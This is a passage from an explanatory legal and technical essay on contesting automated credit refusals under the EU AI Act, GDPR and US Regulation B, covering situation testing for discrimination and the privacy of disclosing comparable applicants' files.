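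The amendments to the AI Act leave it unclear when F could first rely on Article 86. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* include creditworthiness assessment, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. F could argue that Article 86 already applies because credit assessment is on the list, but the lender could reply that no system on the list counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

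Even after December 2027, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that didn't significantly change the design of an old scoring system might never owe F an explanation under Article 86, although it could still owe her one under the GDPR.

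### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has long had a more specific rule for lenders. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. It is not enough for the lender to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026 but did not change the duty to give reasons.

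This standard excludes a reason inferred only from similar cases for much the same reason as the European one.

Yet the commentary lets a lender that uses a scoring system choose its reasons by comparing the applicant with other people. It describes two acceptable methods. The lender can find the factors on which her points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose F's lender really used the weights that the analyst estimated, which were 0.45 for income, 0.45 for debt and 0.10 for tenure. B is the only applicant who passed.

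| Factor | F's points relative to B | F's points relative to the average of all four applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | −0.039 |
| Debt | −0.135 | −0.034 |
| Job tenure | 0 | −0.011 |

Debt alone explains F's refusal when she is compared with B, but income is the main reason, closely followed by debt, when she is compared with everyone. Both explanations use factors that the system scored, so both could be lawful, but they would lead F to do different things before she reapplied.

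The commentary's methods resemble the twin systems that compare feature contributions. A lender can read the points off a simple scorecard, but with a neural network it would have to estimate them first. The American notice also needs less detail than the European explanation. The lender can write "length of employment" without explaining how F's tenure counted against her.

### Using past decisions as evidence

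F can contest the lender's decision without an exact account of its system. The lender refused G after approving B, a weaker applicant, so G already has a good argument for asking a person to review the decision. The GDPR gives people in her position the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, and the Court of Justice treated the right to an explanation as a means of exercising those rights.

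Inconsistency is not generally unlawful for a private lender, though, unless it follows a protected characteristic such as sex or race. One badly treated applicant is not enough to show that, so *situation testing* looks for a pattern among many similar applicants. The name comes from a legal practice in which investigators send matched testers, alike except for a characteristic such as race, to apply for the same job or flat. In 2011, Thanh and colleagues turned this practice into a method for searching records. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) explains how the method works and proposes an extension.

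Suppose F suspects that the lender refused her because she is a woman. The method takes the *k* most similar women and the *k* most similar men from the records, leaving sex and the outcome out of the similarity measure. For a number such as debt, the distance between two applicants is the difference divided by the range of that feature in the data. For a category, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The overall distance is the average across the features. The method then compares how often the lender refused each group:

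Δp = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the share of the similar women who were refused, and p₀ is the share of the similar men. A positive gap is possible evidence of discrimination. Since a small gap could easily arise by chance, the method also calculates a lower bound, using 1.645 for the usual one-sided test at the 5% level:

lower bound = Δp − 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / k]

The gap is statistically significant if this bound is above zero, or above whatever larger difference a court is willing to tolerate.

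| Neighbours in each group | Women refused | Men refused | Gap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 14 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The refusal rates are the same in both rows, but only the larger groups give a significant result. An auditor may therefore be tempted to keep increasing *k*, which brings in people who are less and less like F. A maximum distance can prevent this, but it leaves some applicants with too few neighbours to test. Even at a lender that did not discriminate, an auditor who ran the test for 1,000 women would find a significant gap for about 50 of them by chance. A result for someone who had already complained is therefore more persuasive than the same result found by searching the whole archive.

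### Differences missing from the records

The lender's obvious defence is that the men were better applicants in some way the records do not show; perhaps fewer of them had missed a payment. Matching on income, debt and tenure cannot rule this out.

Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that hidden causes are hard to test for, but they limit the question to what is in the dataset, because they expect it to contain all the relevant information the classifier used. This is a good reply when that expectation is correct, since a system cannot treat F differently because of a missed payment if nobody gave it her payment history. But an outsider's dataset may lack some of the system's inputs, as the COMPAS data did, and the reply fails for an archive of decisions by loan officers, who may have noticed things they never wrote down.

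A better reply is to ask how large the hidden difference would have to be. Suppose the lender refuses 80% of otherwise similar applicants who missed a payment and 30% of those who didn't. For missed payments to explain refusal rates of 70% for similar women and 40% for similar men, 80% of the women but only 20% of the men must have missed one. That is possible, but the lender has the payment histories and can show whether it happened. Alvarez and Ruggieri claim only *prima facie* evidence, which calls for an answer but does not prove the case. Requiring the lender to answer makes sense when it alone holds the full files.

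If the lender's decisions are made by a program that never receives an applicant's sex, two applicants with identical inputs get identical outcomes. Matching men and women on every input would therefore show no gap, even if the lender's criteria heavily disadvantage women. A gap can appear only if the auditor has not matched on something the program uses, such as a postcode, or if the matched applicants differ slightly and some fall on different sides of the decision boundary. In the first case, the gap may well point to a proxy for sex, but the auditor needs to follow up by querying the program.

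This is close to an objection by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, which Alvarez and Ruggieri adopt. Comparing F with men who have the same income assumes that being a woman had no effect on her income. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's example, a bank refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. They compare her with similar women, as before, but look for men similar to the man she would have been. They estimate that he would have a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. This requires a causal model of how sex affects pay and savings. They use the woman's actual figures to infer what is particular to her, change her sex in the model, and recalculate.

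The extended method finds more potential discrimination than ordinary situation testing, partly because of its design, since almost any sensible lender is more likely to approve someone with a higher salary and more savings. The result also depends on the causal model, and Alvarez and Ruggieri say there is no ground truth for choosing one. They treat the model as a view of the problem that the people involved have agreed on. The method is therefore better suited to showing that a neutral rule disadvantages women than to showing that the lender treated F differently because of her sex. EU law calls the former indirect discrimination and sometimes allows a lender to justify it.

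That distinction now matters in the United States. Cullen LLP's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* reports the regulator's conclusion that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow claims based on disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Under that interpretation, a gap between F and men with similar finances might still help show that the lender treated women differently, but a gap between F and hypothetical richer men would probably not help her. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability under other statutes, including the Fair Housing Act and state laws, is unchanged.

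Separate tests for sex and race can also miss discrimination against people who belong to both groups. Suppose that, among applicants like F, the lender refuses 60% of non-white women and 30% of everyone else. If one in ten of the similar women is non-white, the refusal rate for women is 33%, only three points higher than for men. Comparing non-white women with everyone else would reveal a gap of 30 points. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's experiments, testing each characteristic separately failed to capture this kind of discrimination. They add that the law recognises only claims in which someone suffers discrimination on each ground separately.

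### The privacy of retrieved cases

All of this requires using other people's files. Removing A's name may not protect A, since someone who knows roughly what A earns and where A works could recognise the file and learn that the lender refused the loan. A closer match reveals more. If the lender tells F that a successful applicant had the same income and job tenure as her but half her debt, F can work out B's entire record from her own. A hospital that showed a patient the record of the most similar past patient would risk revealing much more sensitive facts, especially if the disease is rare.

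Some uses of past cases need very little disclosure. For a forced outcome, the lender could write: "We refused an applicant whose income, debt and job tenure were all at least as favourable as yours." This sentence states the whole argument from A and reveals to F only a limit on each of A's figures. F has to take the lender's word for it, but a court could check A's file. Situation testing needs only counts, such as 14 refusals among 20 women. Even counts can reveal a person's outcome if everyone in the group had the same one. If the lender says it refused all 20 of the women most like F, anyone who can identify one of them learns that she was refused.

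Rounding the figures or reporting broad ranges also helps, though it can remove the detail that makes a precedent useful. If the lender reports debts only as "under 0.50" or "0.50 and over", F can still see why B's outcome differed from hers. If it reports them as "under 0.70" or "0.70 and over", she and B look the same, and the lender appears to have treated identical applicants differently.

The lender could also invent an applicant with F's income and tenure and a debt of 0.45, run the file through the real system and show F the result. This reveals nobody else's data and fits the Court of Justice's remark about varied data better than B does. An invented case of this kind is probably the best choice for explaining a decision, but it is not evidence of how the lender treated anyone, because it does not record a decision about a real applicant.

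A synthetic archive, in which a program generates fictional applicants who statistically resemble the real ones, is riskier. The program may omit the unusual refusals that an auditor is looking for, or create a gap between men and women that the real records do not contain. It may also reproduce some real files almost exactly. An auditor could use such an archive to develop a test, but should run the final test on the real decisions.

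EU law already recognises this limit for one kind of audit. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow companies to process sensitive data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias, but only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do this effectively. The company must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. A lender could therefore use this permission to test its own decisions by race, but not to give F the records. The amendments do not require the lender to run the test.

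CK's case raised the same conflict, because the expert's list of scores would have contained other people's data. The Court of Justice held that a company which thinks an explanation would reveal such data, or its trade secrets, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person can see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did. An expert could receive the full list in confidence, recalculate the scores using the method the company had described to CK, and tell her only whether they matched.
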